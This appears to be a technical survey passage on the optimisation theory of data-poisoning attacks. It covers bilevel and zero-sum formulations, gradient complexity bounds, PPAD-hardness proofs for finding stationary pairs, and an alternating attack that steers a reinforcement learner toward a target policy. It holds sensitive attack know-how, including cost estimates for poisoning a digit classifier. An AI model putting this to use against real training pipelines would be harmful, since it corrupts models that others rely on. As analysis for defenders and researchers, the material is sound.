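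A short calculation connects the rows. Adding a small penalty, (τ/2)‖w‖², to a merely convex learner's training loss makes the loss strongly convex, with κ about L/τ. The penalty changes the learner's gradient by up to about τD. For a joint pair, this error has to stay near ε, so τ can be about ε/D, and κ about LD/ε. Substituting this κ into √κ ε⁻² gives ε^(−5/2), and into κε⁻⁴ gives ε⁻⁵.

Stationarity for V requires a smaller penalty. The penalty shifts V by up to about τD², which can change the envelope's gradient by about √(LτD²). Keeping that change below ε requires τ to be about ε²/(LD²), which makes κ about L²D²/ε². The same substitutions now give ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁶.

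The lower bound for V has a similar structure. In the hard problems that Wu and colleagues construct, the attacker has to discover about Lh/ε² coordinates one after another, where h is the most that V can rise above its starting value. Between successive coordinates, information has to pass through a chain of about LD/ε of the learner's weights, and each link takes one gradient evaluation. The total is therefore about L²Dh/ε³ gradient evaluations. Poisoned logistic regression need not contain such chains, so an attacker may need far fewer evaluations than the worst case.

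### The rates for a linear model

For a linear classifier, even the worst-case number of gradients can be practical to compute. Telling 1 from 7 involves 13,007 training images with 784 features each, and one exact gradient takes about 40 million arithmetic operations. Suppose that L = 10, h = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the weights lie in a ball of radius 8.3. Apart from a numerical factor, the general bound L²Dh/ε³ is then 1.7 billion gradients, or about 18 hours at a trillion operations per second. The penalty that stabilises the victim's training also makes a stationary attack easier to find. With λ = 0.01, the curvature is at least 0.02 and κ is 500, so the strongly convex bound, √κLh/ε², is 2.2 million gradients, which take about a minute and a half.

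At this scale, sampling random examples takes more computation than using exact gradients. A million exact gradients on the digit data use 13 billion single-example gradients, far fewer than the 10¹² in the noisy row. Ignoring constants, sampling takes less computation for a merely convex learner only when the training set has more than about 1/ε³ examples, which is a million in this case. Sampling may still be the only option for an attacker who sees the data as a stream.

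The simplest method, which alternates one step on the weights with one on the perturbation, is slower. Lin and colleagues prove that it works if the attacker's steps are much shorter than the learner's, so that the weights stay close to their minimum as the perturbation shifts it. For a strongly convex learner, the learner's step length is about κ² times the attacker's, and the method needs on the order of κ²ε⁻² exact gradients. If the learner is convex but not strongly convex, it needs on the order of ε⁻⁶.

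The zero-sum form can take much less computation than the true bilevel problem. With noisy first derivatives and a strongly convex learner, Pan and Yang's count for the bilevel attack was ε⁻⁶ under the usual smoothness assumptions, compared with ε⁻⁴ here. At ε = 0.01 the difference is a factor of 10,000, ignoring κ and other constants. However, the attacker gets only a stationary point of the training loss, which may not be stationary for the clean loss and may not be the worst attack even by the zero-sum measure. In the one-weight example, δ = 3 passes every first-order test for V, but its training loss is 0.2, a fifth of the maximum.

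## Nonconvex-nonconcave problems, where even stationary points are hard to find

When the learner is a neural network, the training loss is not convex in the weights and usually not concave in the perturbation, so the zero-sum attack is a nonconvex-nonconcave problem. The value function V still exists, but computing V(δ) requires finding the learner's global minimum, which is NP-hard in general. Much of the theory is therefore about the joint stationary pair, a weaker target that can be checked from the two gradients.

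### Joint stationary pairs

Write W for the set of allowed weights. A pair (δ, w) is an ε-joint stationary pair if

⟨∂ℓ/∂δ, δ′ − δ⟩ ≤ ε for every δ′ in Δ, and

⟨∂ℓ/∂w, w − w′⟩ ≤ ε for every w′ in W.

Each condition limits one player's best linear improvement while the other player stays fixed.

Gradient descent-ascent gives another way to describe these pairs. In this method, the learner steps downhill and the attacker steps uphill at the same time:

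w⁺ = P(w − ∂ℓ/∂w), δ⁺ = P(δ + ∂ℓ/∂δ),

where P projects each variable onto its own allowed set. If the updates leave a pair exactly where it is, neither player has any first-order improvement. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that the approximate versions also match, up to a polynomial change in the tolerance.

This description also explains why a joint stationary pair always exists when both sets are convex, closed and bounded. The update is then a continuous map from the allowed pairs to themselves. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that every such map leaves at least one point in place, but it does not provide a way to find that point.

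Bernasconi and colleagues call joint stationarity a very weak condition, because any pair that meets a standard definition of a local min-max solution is also jointly stationary. The converse is false, since a pair can be jointly stationary even when the learner's weights are at a maximum of the training loss.

### The order of play

The poisoner moves first and the learner replies. If the training loss were convex in w and concave in δ, the order would not matter. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, show that it can matter a great deal otherwise. One of their examples is

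ℓ(w, δ) = sin(w + δ).

The player who moves second can set the loss, so the min-max value is 1, where the attacker chooses δ after seeing w, and the max-min value is −1, where the learner chooses w after seeing δ. Both partial derivatives equal cos(w + δ), so a pair (w, δ) is jointly stationary whenever the cosine is zero, including pairs with loss 1 and pairs with loss −1. An attacker who found a pair with loss 1 might think the attack had succeeded, but a learner who retrained on the same data would reach −1.

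Curvature can distinguish the two orders where slopes cannot. With the signs changed so that the attacker maximises and moves first, another example from Jin and colleagues is

ℓ(w, δ) = w² − 5wδ + δ².

The pair (0, 0) is jointly stationary. With w fixed at 0, the loss is δ², which rises as the attacker moves in either direction. When the learner retrains, its best reply to δ is w = 2.5δ, which gives V(δ) = −5.25δ², so every move away from δ = 0 makes the attack worse. Jin and colleagues capture this by defining a local minimax point as one where the second player is at a local optimum and the first player cannot gain by a small move once the second player has made a small adjustment in reply.

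The best attack need not be part of a joint stationary pair that the learner would actually reach. A third example, again with the signs changed, is

ℓ(w, δ) = cos w − 0.2δw,

with δ between −1 and 1 and w between −2π and 2π. The learner's best reply is near π if δ is positive and near −π if δ is negative. Close to zero, V(δ) is about −1 − 0.63|δ|, so δ = 0 is the best attack. At that point the learner is equally happy with w = π and w = −π, and the attacker's slope is −0.63 at one and 0.63 at the other. The only weight that makes the pair stationary is w = 0, where the training loss is at its highest. A search for joint stationary pairs would either miss the best attack or pair it with the worst-trained model.

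### Why descent-ascent can go round in circles

Even a very simple loss can defeat simultaneous updates. Take ℓ(w, δ) = wδ without any limits on either variable. The only joint stationary pair is (0, 0). With step size η, the updates are

w⁺ = w − ηδ, δ⁺ = δ + ηw,

and squaring and adding them gives

(w⁺)² + (δ⁺)² = (1 + η²)(w² + δ²).

Every step therefore moves the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the origin about once every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is 145 times as far away as it started. With a smaller step size, the pair still spirals outward, but more slowly. If the players instead take turns, so that the attacker responds to the learner's new weight, the pair circles indefinitely at roughly the same distance.

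The difficulty here comes from the algorithm. The loss wδ is linear in each variable, so it is convex-concave, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that first-order methods can solve smooth problems of this kind. One such method, extragradient, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to step from the original point. With η = 0.1, the distance to (0, 0) falls to 0.7 percent of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

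No algorithm can be as reliable for nonconvex-nonconcave problems as projected ascent is for maximizing a single objective. The guarantee for projected ascent relies on that objective rising at every step and being bounded above. In descent-ascent, the learner's steps lower the loss and the attacker's steps raise it again, so the loss does not measure progress.

Exact best replies have the same problem. Suppose that w and δ must lie between −1 and 1 and that both start at 1, so the loss wδ is 1. The learner moves to w = −1, which lowers the loss to −1, and the attacker answers with δ = −1, which raises it back to 1. The learner then returns to w = 1 and the attacker to δ = 1, so both are back where they started, even though each move changed the loss by 2 in the mover's favor.

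Daskalakis and colleagues use paths like this to explain why min-max problems are so much harder than minimisation. If both players were minimising the same function, its value would fall along any path of improving moves, so the value at a point would give some information about how far along the path it was. In a min-max problem, the same few values can recur along a very long path, so the values and gradients near one point may give an algorithm almost no information about where the path ends.

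### PPAD and CLS

Complexity theorists describe such searches with a class of problems called PPAD. In its standard problem, every node of a directed graph has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. At least one must exist, because the path has to stop somewhere. But the graph is given only as a short program that computes a node's neighbours. If the nodes have 100-bit names, there can be about 10³⁰ of them, and following the path one node at a time may take far too long.

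A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. PPAD includes the problems of finding Nash equilibria of finite games, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. A PPAD-complete problem is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD.

CLS, the complexity class for finding first-order stationary points of a single objective, has a similar standard problem, but each node also has a score that increases along every path. The score corresponds to the attacker's objective, which rises during gradient ascent. CLS is contained in PPAD, so PPAD-hardness is a stronger result than CLS-hardness.

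CLS-hardness for a single objective applies only at very high accuracy, so gradient ascent can still reach moderate accuracy. But for joint stationary pairs, the strongest results rule out even algorithms that run in time polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension.

### Hardness with coupled constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues published the first result of this kind in 2021. They considered pairs from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most r. If the gradient never exceeds 1, the smoothness constant is 10 and ε is 0.01, every allowed pair meets this condition when r is below 0.01, because neither player can gain more than ε over so short a distance. With these constants, such a pair always exists for r up to about 0.045, but finding one is PPAD-hard in general when r is about 0.032 or more. When r is comparable to the size of the whole allowed set, such a pair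 may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

These results rely on coupled constraints, where one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position. The proof requires the two players to stay close together. Poisoning problems do not usually have coupled constraints, since the attacker's budget restricts the data regardless of the learner's weights.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, point out that the 2021 hardness result applies even when the objective is linear in one player's variables. Efficient algorithms exist for such problems when the players' constraints are separate, so the hardness must come from the coupling. They also give a much simpler proof, using games that are the same for both players apart from a change of sign, that finding a stationary pair in which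 both make the same choice is PPAD-complete. Unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, this rules out fast convergence in general when both players run the same algorithm. It left open whether an attacker and a learner running different algorithms could converge quickly.

### The February 2026 proof

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a joint stationary pair is PPAD-hard even without coupled constraints, when every variable of either player can range freely between 0 and 1. The result holds even when 1/ε and the smoothness constant are only polynomial in the number of variables.

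Many proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to find rely on one player imitating the other. This is difficult to arrange in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by matching the other's strategy, the other gains by choosing a different one. Earlier work solved this problem with coupled constraints, which keep the players' strategies close.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni start with Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem in which each node of a circuit must be assigned 0, 1 or undecided so that every gate is satisfied. The circuit may contain loops, so the values cannot simply be computed from inputs to outputs. Each player receives a block of coordinates for each node. The node has the value 1 if the two players' blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together.

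The objective contains a term for each gate. When a node should be 0, this term reduces to a multiple of the squared distance between the players' coordinates, which one player tries to increase and the other to reduce. The first player's coordinate moves away, the second player's follows, and both end up at the same end of the interval, where the distance is close to zero. When the node should be 1, an additional term is meant to push the blocks apart.

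Each node also feeds other gates, which adds an unwanted contribution to the slopes of its coordinates. The construction cancels most of this contribution in some copies by making n copies of each node's coordinates and multiplying the squared distance in each copy by a different number from an evenly spaced grid that runs from negative to positive. This works because the unwanted contribution grows at most like log n, whereas the range of the grid grows like n.

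The term that pushes the blocks apart has to vanish when they coincide, to keep the unwanted contribution small. But Brouwer's theorem then implies that the term has a stationary pair where the blocks do coincide, and a node that should be 1 could end up as 0. Bernasconi and Castiglioni cannot remove these false solutions, so they make them hard to find. They build the term from a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality, so that any false solution would solve it. Every joint stationary pair therefore solves either the circuit puzzle or the variational inequality.

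### Three stronger results

The February result depends on the belief that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. It also did not rule out a method that uses few gradients but performs an enormous amount of computation between them. Other researchers had recently found such a method for a related fixed-point problem.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues closed this gap by proving that some smooth problems require exponentially many queries to the objective or its gradient. They added to the circuit puzzle a new kind of gate that an algorithm can evaluate only by querying it, and used a known lower bound for finding Brouwer fixed points. The result holds without any assumption about PPAD, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries.

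*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic objectives in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. Hardness therefore doesn't require an objective elaborate enough to contain whole circuits. The gradient of such a quadratic is linear and easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in how the players' incentives interact. The construction replaces circuit gates with polynomial terms of sharply decreasing size, so that the large terms fix their variables before the small ones have much influence. This leaves cubic terms, which the proof simulates with further quadratic gadgets. Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan obtained similar results at the same time.

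All these constructions need more variables as the problem grows. In October 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues studied the smallest case, where each player controls a single number between 0 and 1. Finding a joint stationary pair is CLS-hard even in this case, and any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case. If either player had two or more variables, a lower bound would follow from ordinary minimisation, because the objective could depend only on that player's variables.

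With two variables, moderate accuracy is still feasible. A grid search takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, or about 10,000 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The CLS-hardness again applies only at much higher accuracy. Whether the two-variable problem is also PPAD-hard remains open.

### What the results mean for an attacker

These theorems concern the worst problem in a large family, and the hard problems in the proofs are artificial. The February construction uses more than 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) copies per node and a tolerance below 2⁻¹⁴⁰. A more efficient proof might need far fewer variables, but the existing one does not show that any network of practical size is hard to poison.

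The query bound has a similar limitation. "Exponential" here means at least 2 raised to a constant multiple of dᶜ, where d is the number of variables and c is a positive constant that may be small. If c were 0.1 and the multiple were 1, the bound would guarantee only that a problem with a million variables needs at least about 16 queries. The theorem proves that the number of queries eventually grows faster than any polynomial in d, but it does not predict how much computation a particular attack needs.

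The natural goal for an attacker who moves first is a stationary point of V, so the attacker also doesn't need a joint stationary pair. Jin and colleagues show that the process does not cycle if, after every change to the data, the learner comes within ξ of the lowest possible training loss and the attacker then takes a gradient step with those weights held fixed. After T attacker steps, the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope of V is on average at most 4Lξ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

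This guarantee needs very accurate training. With L = 10 and ξ = 0.01, the second term is 0.4, so the gradient could still be about 0.63 however long the attack lasts. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would require ξ = 0.0000025. The number of attacker steps, each of which needs a training run, also grows like 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the learner gets close to a global minimum every time, and gradient descent on a neural network is not generally guaranteed to do so. Further assumptions about the learner can restore convergence.

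In practice, attackers often alternate between training the model for a limited time and changing the perturbation. This is too little training to satisfy Jin and colleagues' assumption, and the May lower bound rules out a general guarantee that the scheme will reach a joint stationary pair in a polynomial number of steps. Jin and colleagues prove that as the learner's steps become much longer than the attacker's, the stable stopping points of descent-ascent become local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. Their theorem does not guarantee that descent-ascent will reach one of these points.

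*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) nevertheless aims to find exact joint stationary pairs. Given the lower bounds, a method with a polynomial guarantee has to exploit structure beyond smoothness.

### An alternating attack on a reinforcement learner

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) uses an alternating scheme for a problem of this kind. The victim learns by trial and error in an environment it shares with another agent, its peer. The attacker controls the peer during training and changes its behaviour so that the victim learns a particular rule for choosing actions, called the target policy. The attacker also tries to keep the peer close to its usual behaviour so that the attack is hard to notice.

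The smallest example has one round. The peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, r for doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. Normally the peer always chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a. Suppose r = 0.7 and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer chooses a with probability p, the victim's expected reward is p for a and 1 − p for b. To make doing nothing better by a margin of 0.05, the attacker has to lower p to 0.65. If r were below 0.5, the attack would be impossible, because either a or b would always have an expected reward of at least 0.5. In larger environments, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a successful attack exists.

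For neural policies, they replace the strict requirement with a min-max problem. Let δ be the parameters of the peer's policy and w those of the victim's. The attacker minimises, and the victim maximises,

C(δ) + λ[R(w, δ) − R(target, δ)].

C measures how far the peer departs from its usual behaviour, R is the victim's expected reward, and λ sets the importance of success. The bracketed term is the reward the victim gains by using its own policy instead of the target policy. Only R(w, δ) depends on w, so the victim is maximising its reward.

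The one-round game shows how alternation can behave. When the peer normally takes a single action, C is the cross-entropy, −log p. With λ = 5, the attacker gains by lowering p while the victim chooses a. Once p falls below 0.7, a retrained victim does nothing, the bracket becomes zero, and the attacker gains by raising p again. The attack hovers around p = 0.7, which is the optimum of this min-max problem but leaves the victim indifferent between the two actions. At the joint stationary pair, the victim chooses a with probability 2/7 and otherwise does nothing, but a newly trained victim could settle on either action. To be sure of the result, the attacker would have to require a margin.

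In the full algorithm, the victim first trains for 10,000 time steps against the initial peer. In each round, it then trains for another 5,000 steps before the attacker updates the peer. Both updates use proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Mohammadi and colleagues recognise that the problem is nonconvex-nonconcave and that the order of play matters. This is one reason the victim trains for five times as many episodes as the attacker in each round. They also cite earlier experiments in which alternating updates worked better than simultaneous descent-ascent on similar problems.

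The main tests used two simulated environments. In the simpler one, the victim and its peer move along a line, and the victim earns more reward the closer it is to a goal. Under the target policy, the victim stops between 0.25 and 0.75 units short of the goal. The peer normally walks to the goal and stays there. The victim cannot pass through the peer, so the attacker can use the peer as an obstacle. The second environment is a plane, where the victim can walk around the peer but loses reward if it comes too close. For each value of λ, the researchers trained five attackers and then five new victims against each attacker.

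With large enough λ, the alternating attack brought victims closer to the target policy than the simple hand-written attacks did. It also kept the peer closer to its usual behaviour, except on the line, where one hand-written attack did about equally well. Giving both players the same amount of training per round generally made the attack less successful. These results support the emphasis on training the victim between attacker updates. Because they come from newly trained victims, they are also good evidence that the attacks work.

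These results are weaker evidence that the algorithm solves the min-max problem well. In the plane, an attacker trained against a victim with fixed random parameters brought new victims about as close to the target policy as the full method did. This simplification worked less well on the line, and in a separate navigation task all the methods performed similarly. Some of these attacks therefore succeeded without an accurate model of the victim's learning, and their success does not show whether the alternating updates reached a joint stationary pair or a stationary point of V.

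## Conditions on the learner that make a stationarity guarantee valid

The guarantee for projected ascent requires the hyper-objective F to have a finite smoothness constant, and whether it does depends on the learner. If a tiny change in the data can move the trained weights a long way, F may have very steep slopes, kinks or jumps. Under the strongest assumptions about the learner, F is smooth everywhere. As researchers relax these assumptions, they can prove less about F, and the attacker usually needs more computation.

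### Strong convexity

Chen and colleagues analyze F²SA under the standard assumptions. The training loss must be strongly convex, with minimum curvature μ. The attacker's objective U, the gradients of U and ℓ, and the second derivatives of ℓ must all change at bounded rates. If κ is the largest of these bounds divided by μ, then F has a smoothness constant of order κ³.

The κ³ factor comes from the hypergradient, −JᵀH⁻¹∇U. When δ moves a distance t, the trained weights can move by about κt. This changes the Hessian H by order κt and its inverse by up to 1/μ² times as much, which gives a factor of 1/μ³. The value function V doesn't require the inverse, and its smoothness constant is at most 2κL. For logistic regression with κ = 500, κ³ is 125 million, while 2κ is 1,000.

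These are worst-case figures. In the one-weight example κ is at least 10, so κ³ is at least 1,000, but the true smoothness constant of F is 2. The proven bounds may also be loose. Chen and colleagues bound the number of noisy gradients that F²SA needs by about κ¹¹ε⁻⁶, while the strongest lower bound they cite grows only as κ⁴.

Strong convexity is not enough if the second derivatives can jump. Suppose the learner minimises

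½w² + ½max(w, 0)² − δw.

The curvature is 1 for negative weights and 2 for positive ones, so the learner's solution is δ when δ is negative and δ/2 when δ is positive. If U(w) = w, F has a kink at zero, where its slope drops from 1 to ½. The squared hinge loss, which some support vector machines use, has the same kind of jump in its curvature.

### Uniform convexity

Some convex losses have a unique minimum but are too flat there to be strongly convex. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, study losses that satisfy

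ℓ(w′, δ) ≥ ℓ(w, δ) + ⟨∇ℓ(w, δ), w′ − w⟩ + (μ/p)‖w′ − w‖^p

for some p of at least 2. Strong convexity is the case p = 2. Larger values of p allow flatter minima, as in regression that penalises the fourth power of each error.

An example with p = 4 is the loss ℓ = ¼w⁴ − δw, which the learner minimizes at w = ∛δ. Moving δ from 0 to 0.001 therefore moves the weight from 0 to 0.1. The curvature at w = 0 is zero, so the usual hypergradient formula would divide by zero there.

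Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to w^(p−1) instead of w. They prove that F is differentiable and that, over a short distance t, its gradient changes by at most a constant times t^(1/(p−1)). This guarantee is weaker than a finite smoothness constant. For p = 4, a move of 0.001 can change the gradient by up to 0.1 times the constant.

The theorem also requires the attacker's objective to be flat in the same places as the training loss. In the example, U(w) = w³ meets this condition and gives F(δ) = δ. The clean loss ½(w − 1)² does not, and gives an F with infinite slope at δ = 0. We have no reason to expect an ordinary poisoning objective to be flat at those weights, so this result may be of limited use to an attacker.

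The computation also grows quickly with p. The paper's algorithm, UniBiO, needs on the order of ε^(−5p+6) noisy gradients or Hessian-vector products, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, that is 10⁴ for p = 2 and 10¹⁴ for p = 4. Wu and colleagues do not know whether this exponent is the best possible for p above 2, but in their synthetic tests with p = 2, 4, 6 and 8, convergence slowed as p increased.

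### Several minimisers, and who breaks the tie

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition allows the learner to have many minimisers and a nonconvex loss. It requires

‖∇ℓ(w, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ[ℓ(w, δ) − min ℓ],

where the minimum is over w. The gradient can vanish only where the training loss is as low as possible, so gradient descent cannot stall anywhere else.

Consider a learner with two weights who minimises ½(w₁ − δ)². The weight w₂ has no effect on the training loss, as can happen in a model with more weights than the data can determine. The PL condition holds with μ = 1. After training, w₁ equals δ, but w₂ could be anything. Suppose that the attacker's objective is

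U(w) = 2w₁w₂/(1 + w₂²).

Depending on w₂, the attacker ends up with anything from −|δ| to |δ|.

The optimistic convention assumes that the learner picks the minimiser best for the attacker, so F(δ) = |δ|. The pessimistic convention assumes that it picks the one worst for the attacker, so F(δ) = −|δ|. (Papers on bilevel optimisation usually have the leader minimise, which reverses the signs.) A defender who wants a safe estimate should use the optimistic value, because the attacker cannot achieve more than that against any fully trained model. The attacker can count on only the pessimistic value. A real learner may match neither value. In this example, gradient descent never changes w₂, so the attacker gets 0 if w₂ starts at 0.

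Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Select-then-differentiate* that F can be differentiable under the optimistic convention even when the learner has infinitely many minimisers. They assume that the minimisers form a connected, bounded set, that a PL inequality holds near this set, and that every other stationary point is a local maximum. F then has a continuous gradient in any region where the attacker's best minimiser is unique for every δ. The hypergradient formula still applies, with H⁻¹ replaced by a pseudoinverse, which inverts H along curved directions and is zero along flat ones.

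If the learner's best weights are not unique, F can have kinks. In the two-weight example, the best choice is w₂ = 1 for positive δ and w₂ = −1 for negative δ. At δ = 0 every w₂ is equally good, and F = |δ| has a kink there. Masiha's team construct a smooth problem in which ties like this produce infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval.

A finite smoothness constant also requires non-degeneracy, which means that along the set of minimisers, U must curve strictly downward away from the attacker's best point. *Select-then-differentiate* includes an example in which the best minimiser is always unique but degenerate. At one point the slope of F is zero, and a move of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ changes it to about 0.015, so no fixed step length is safe there.

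The attacker also has to find the best minimiser. The method in the paper draws N samples near the set of minimisers, keeps the one with the best value of U and computes the hypergradient there. If the set has dimension k, part of the selection error shrinks only like N^(−1/k). For k = 20, halving that part takes about a million times as many samples. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case, because choosing the best minimiser is a global optimisation problem.

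### What remains when the best minimiser is not unique

Chen, Li and So (2025), in *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization*, drop the uniqueness requirement. They instead assume that the PL condition holds for all weights, that the minimisers form a convex set, that the learner has no constraints and that ℓ has Lipschitz second derivatives.

They show that the set of minimisers then changes smoothly with δ, a property they call set smoothness. Any minimiser for the perturbation halfway between δ₁ and δ₂ lies within a constant times ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² of the average of some minimiser for δ₁ and some minimiser for δ₂. It follows that F may have kinks, but they all bend the same way. For an attacker who maximises, the optimistic F has only V-shaped kinks and the pessimistic F has only inverted-V kinks.

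A function has no gradient at a kink, so Chen, Li and So use Clarke stationarity. The Clarke slopes at a point are the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. A point is Clarke stationary if zero is one of its Clarke slopes. In the two-weight example, the gradient of F is −1 on one side of δ = 0 and 1 on the other, so the Clarke slopes at δ = 0 run from −1 to 1 and include zero.

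Stopping at δ = 0 is sensible for the pessimistic attacker, because it maximises −|δ|. But the optimistic attacker maximises |δ| and could gain at a rate of 1 by moving in either direction. At every kink in the optimistic F inside the budget, some small move improves the attack. Clarke stationarity is therefore weaker than the ε-first-order stationarity that gradient ascent achieves on a smooth objective.

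Reaching even this target takes a lot of computation. The algorithm compares F at two nearby perturbations along a random direction and uses the difference to update δ. If δ has m coordinates, the algorithm needs on the order of m/ε⁴ steps. With the 784 features of a digit image and ε = 0.1, that is about 8 million steps. Each step evaluates F twice, and each evaluation requires training the model and then finding the best or worst minimiser.

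Requiring the PL condition to hold for all weights also restricts the set of minimisers a loss can have. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, point out that a twice-differentiable loss with this property has either a single minimiser or an unbounded set of them. Many models are trained with a penalty on large weights, which usually keeps the minimisers within a bounded region. When it does, assuming the PL condition for all weights implies that the minimiser is unique.

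Their own analysis requires the PL inequality only near the minimisers and does not need a unique best minimiser. However, it guarantees only a still weaker property, Goldstein stationarity, which allows slopes from different points within a distance ρ to cancel. If the minimisers form a curve and ε = ρ = 0.1, their bound on the number of training gradients is about 10⁵⁴, not counting a further factor for the dimension of δ.

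### Convexity alone is too weak

Now suppose the learner minimises δw over weights between −1 and 1. This loss is convex in w but has no curvature. The learner chooses w = 1 if δ is negative and w = −1 if δ is positive, and at δ = 0 every weight in the interval minimises the loss. With the clean loss U(w) = ½(w − 1)², F is 0 for negative δ and 2 for positive δ.

The slope of F is zero on both sides of the jump. An attacker at δ = −0.001 therefore passes any gradient-based test but has done no damage, even though a move of 0.002 would do the most damage possible.

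Adding ½μw² to the training loss removes the jump. The learner's weight becomes −δ/μ, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so it changes continuously, at a rate of 1/μ. With μ = 0.01, F rises from 0 to 2 as δ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, and its slope reaches 200. The penalty makes the theory apply, but an attacker who starts below −0.01 still gets a zero gradient, so the stationary points are no more informative than before.

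In the zero-sum form, the attacker's objective has no jump even without the penalty. This objective is the lowest training loss, V(δ) = −|δ|, which is continuous even though the weights jump at its maximum, δ = 0. This is why guarantees for the zero-sum attack can hold with a merely convex learner.

The trouble with F also arises outside contrived examples with one weight. Wu and colleagues cite work by Chen, Xu and Zhang (2024) showing that, for general convex learners, F can be discontinuous and may have no stationary points, and that finding a small hypergradient is intractable. Chen and colleagues cite the same work as showing that any bound on the number of steps must depend on the dimension. Many algorithms look for stationary points of a reformulated problem instead, but *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* concludes from this work that most of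 them cannot be relied on to find points that are nearly stationary for F.

### Learners with kinks or constraints

Many standard learners have kinks in their training loss. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has one, and so do neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The lasso, a form of regression that sets unimportant weights to exactly zero, has a kink in its penalty. A one-weight version minimises

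½(w − δ)² + λ|w|.

The learner's weight w is 0 whenever δ is between −λ and λ. F is constant on that interval, so every perturbation inside it is stationary. Outside the interval, w increases with δ at a slope of 1, so F usually has kinks at the two ends.

Constraints on the weights have a similar effect. If the learner minimises ½(w − δ)² over weights from 0 to 1, its solution is δ clipped to that range. With U(w) = w, F has a V-shaped kink at δ = 0 and a peak-shaped one at δ = 1, so F has neither of the two forms that provide smoothness guarantees. Chen, Li and So give a closely related example to explain why their theorem excludes constrained learners.

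*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* covers convex learners of this kind, including those with a hinge loss, a lasso penalty or constraints. It adds a small multiple of ‖w‖² to the training problem to make the minimiser unique, and uses a Moreau envelope with parameter α to smooth the kinks. In the lasso example, setting α = 0.01 turns the flat stretch around δ = 0 into a slope of about 0.01, which gives the attacker a direction to follow. The modified F can still have kinks, so the algorithm samples gradients at random points near the current δ, which almost never fall on a kink.

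The algorithm then gradually shrinks both changes. If the perturbations converge, their limit is stationary for the original problem provided that two conditions hold there. One is a second-order condition, which ensures that the learner's answer is unique and stable near the limit. The other is a constraint qualification, which ensures that the usual equations for a constrained minimum are valid. These conditions need to hold only at the limit, not for every perturbation, so they are much easier to satisfy than strong convexity.

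In the paper's poisoning test, a rise in the victim's error would show only that the method can produce a harmful attack. Showing that the attack is also stationary would require checking the two conditions at the final perturbation. The theory does not extend to ReLU networks, whose training loss is not convex in the weights.

Constraint qualifications also matter for penalty methods, which often replace "w minimises the training loss" with the constraint "the training loss at w is no higher than its minimum". If the training loss is ½w² and the attacker maximises U(w) = w, only w = 0 satisfies the constraint, so it is the solution. The standard optimality conditions, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, require the slope of U to equal some multiple of the slope of the constraint. At w = 0, the slope of U is 1 and the slope of the constraint is 0, so no multiple works and the solution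 does not satisfy the KKT conditions.

*On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can happen even when the training loss satisfies the PL condition. Points near the solution can still satisfy an approximate version of the conditions. At w = 0.01, the slope of the constraint is 0.01, and a multiplier of 100 balances the equation. The multiplier grows without limit as w approaches the solution, so a convergence proof that assumes bounded multipliers does not apply. Replacing the constraint with "the gradient of the training loss is zero" avoids the problem in this example, because the slope of that gradient is 1.

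### A full theorem for federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current weights, each device returns an update based on its own data, and the server combines the updates. A malicious device can poison training by returning a harmful update. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defence in which the server first chooses a policy for combining updates, and the attacker responds with a policy for corrupting them.

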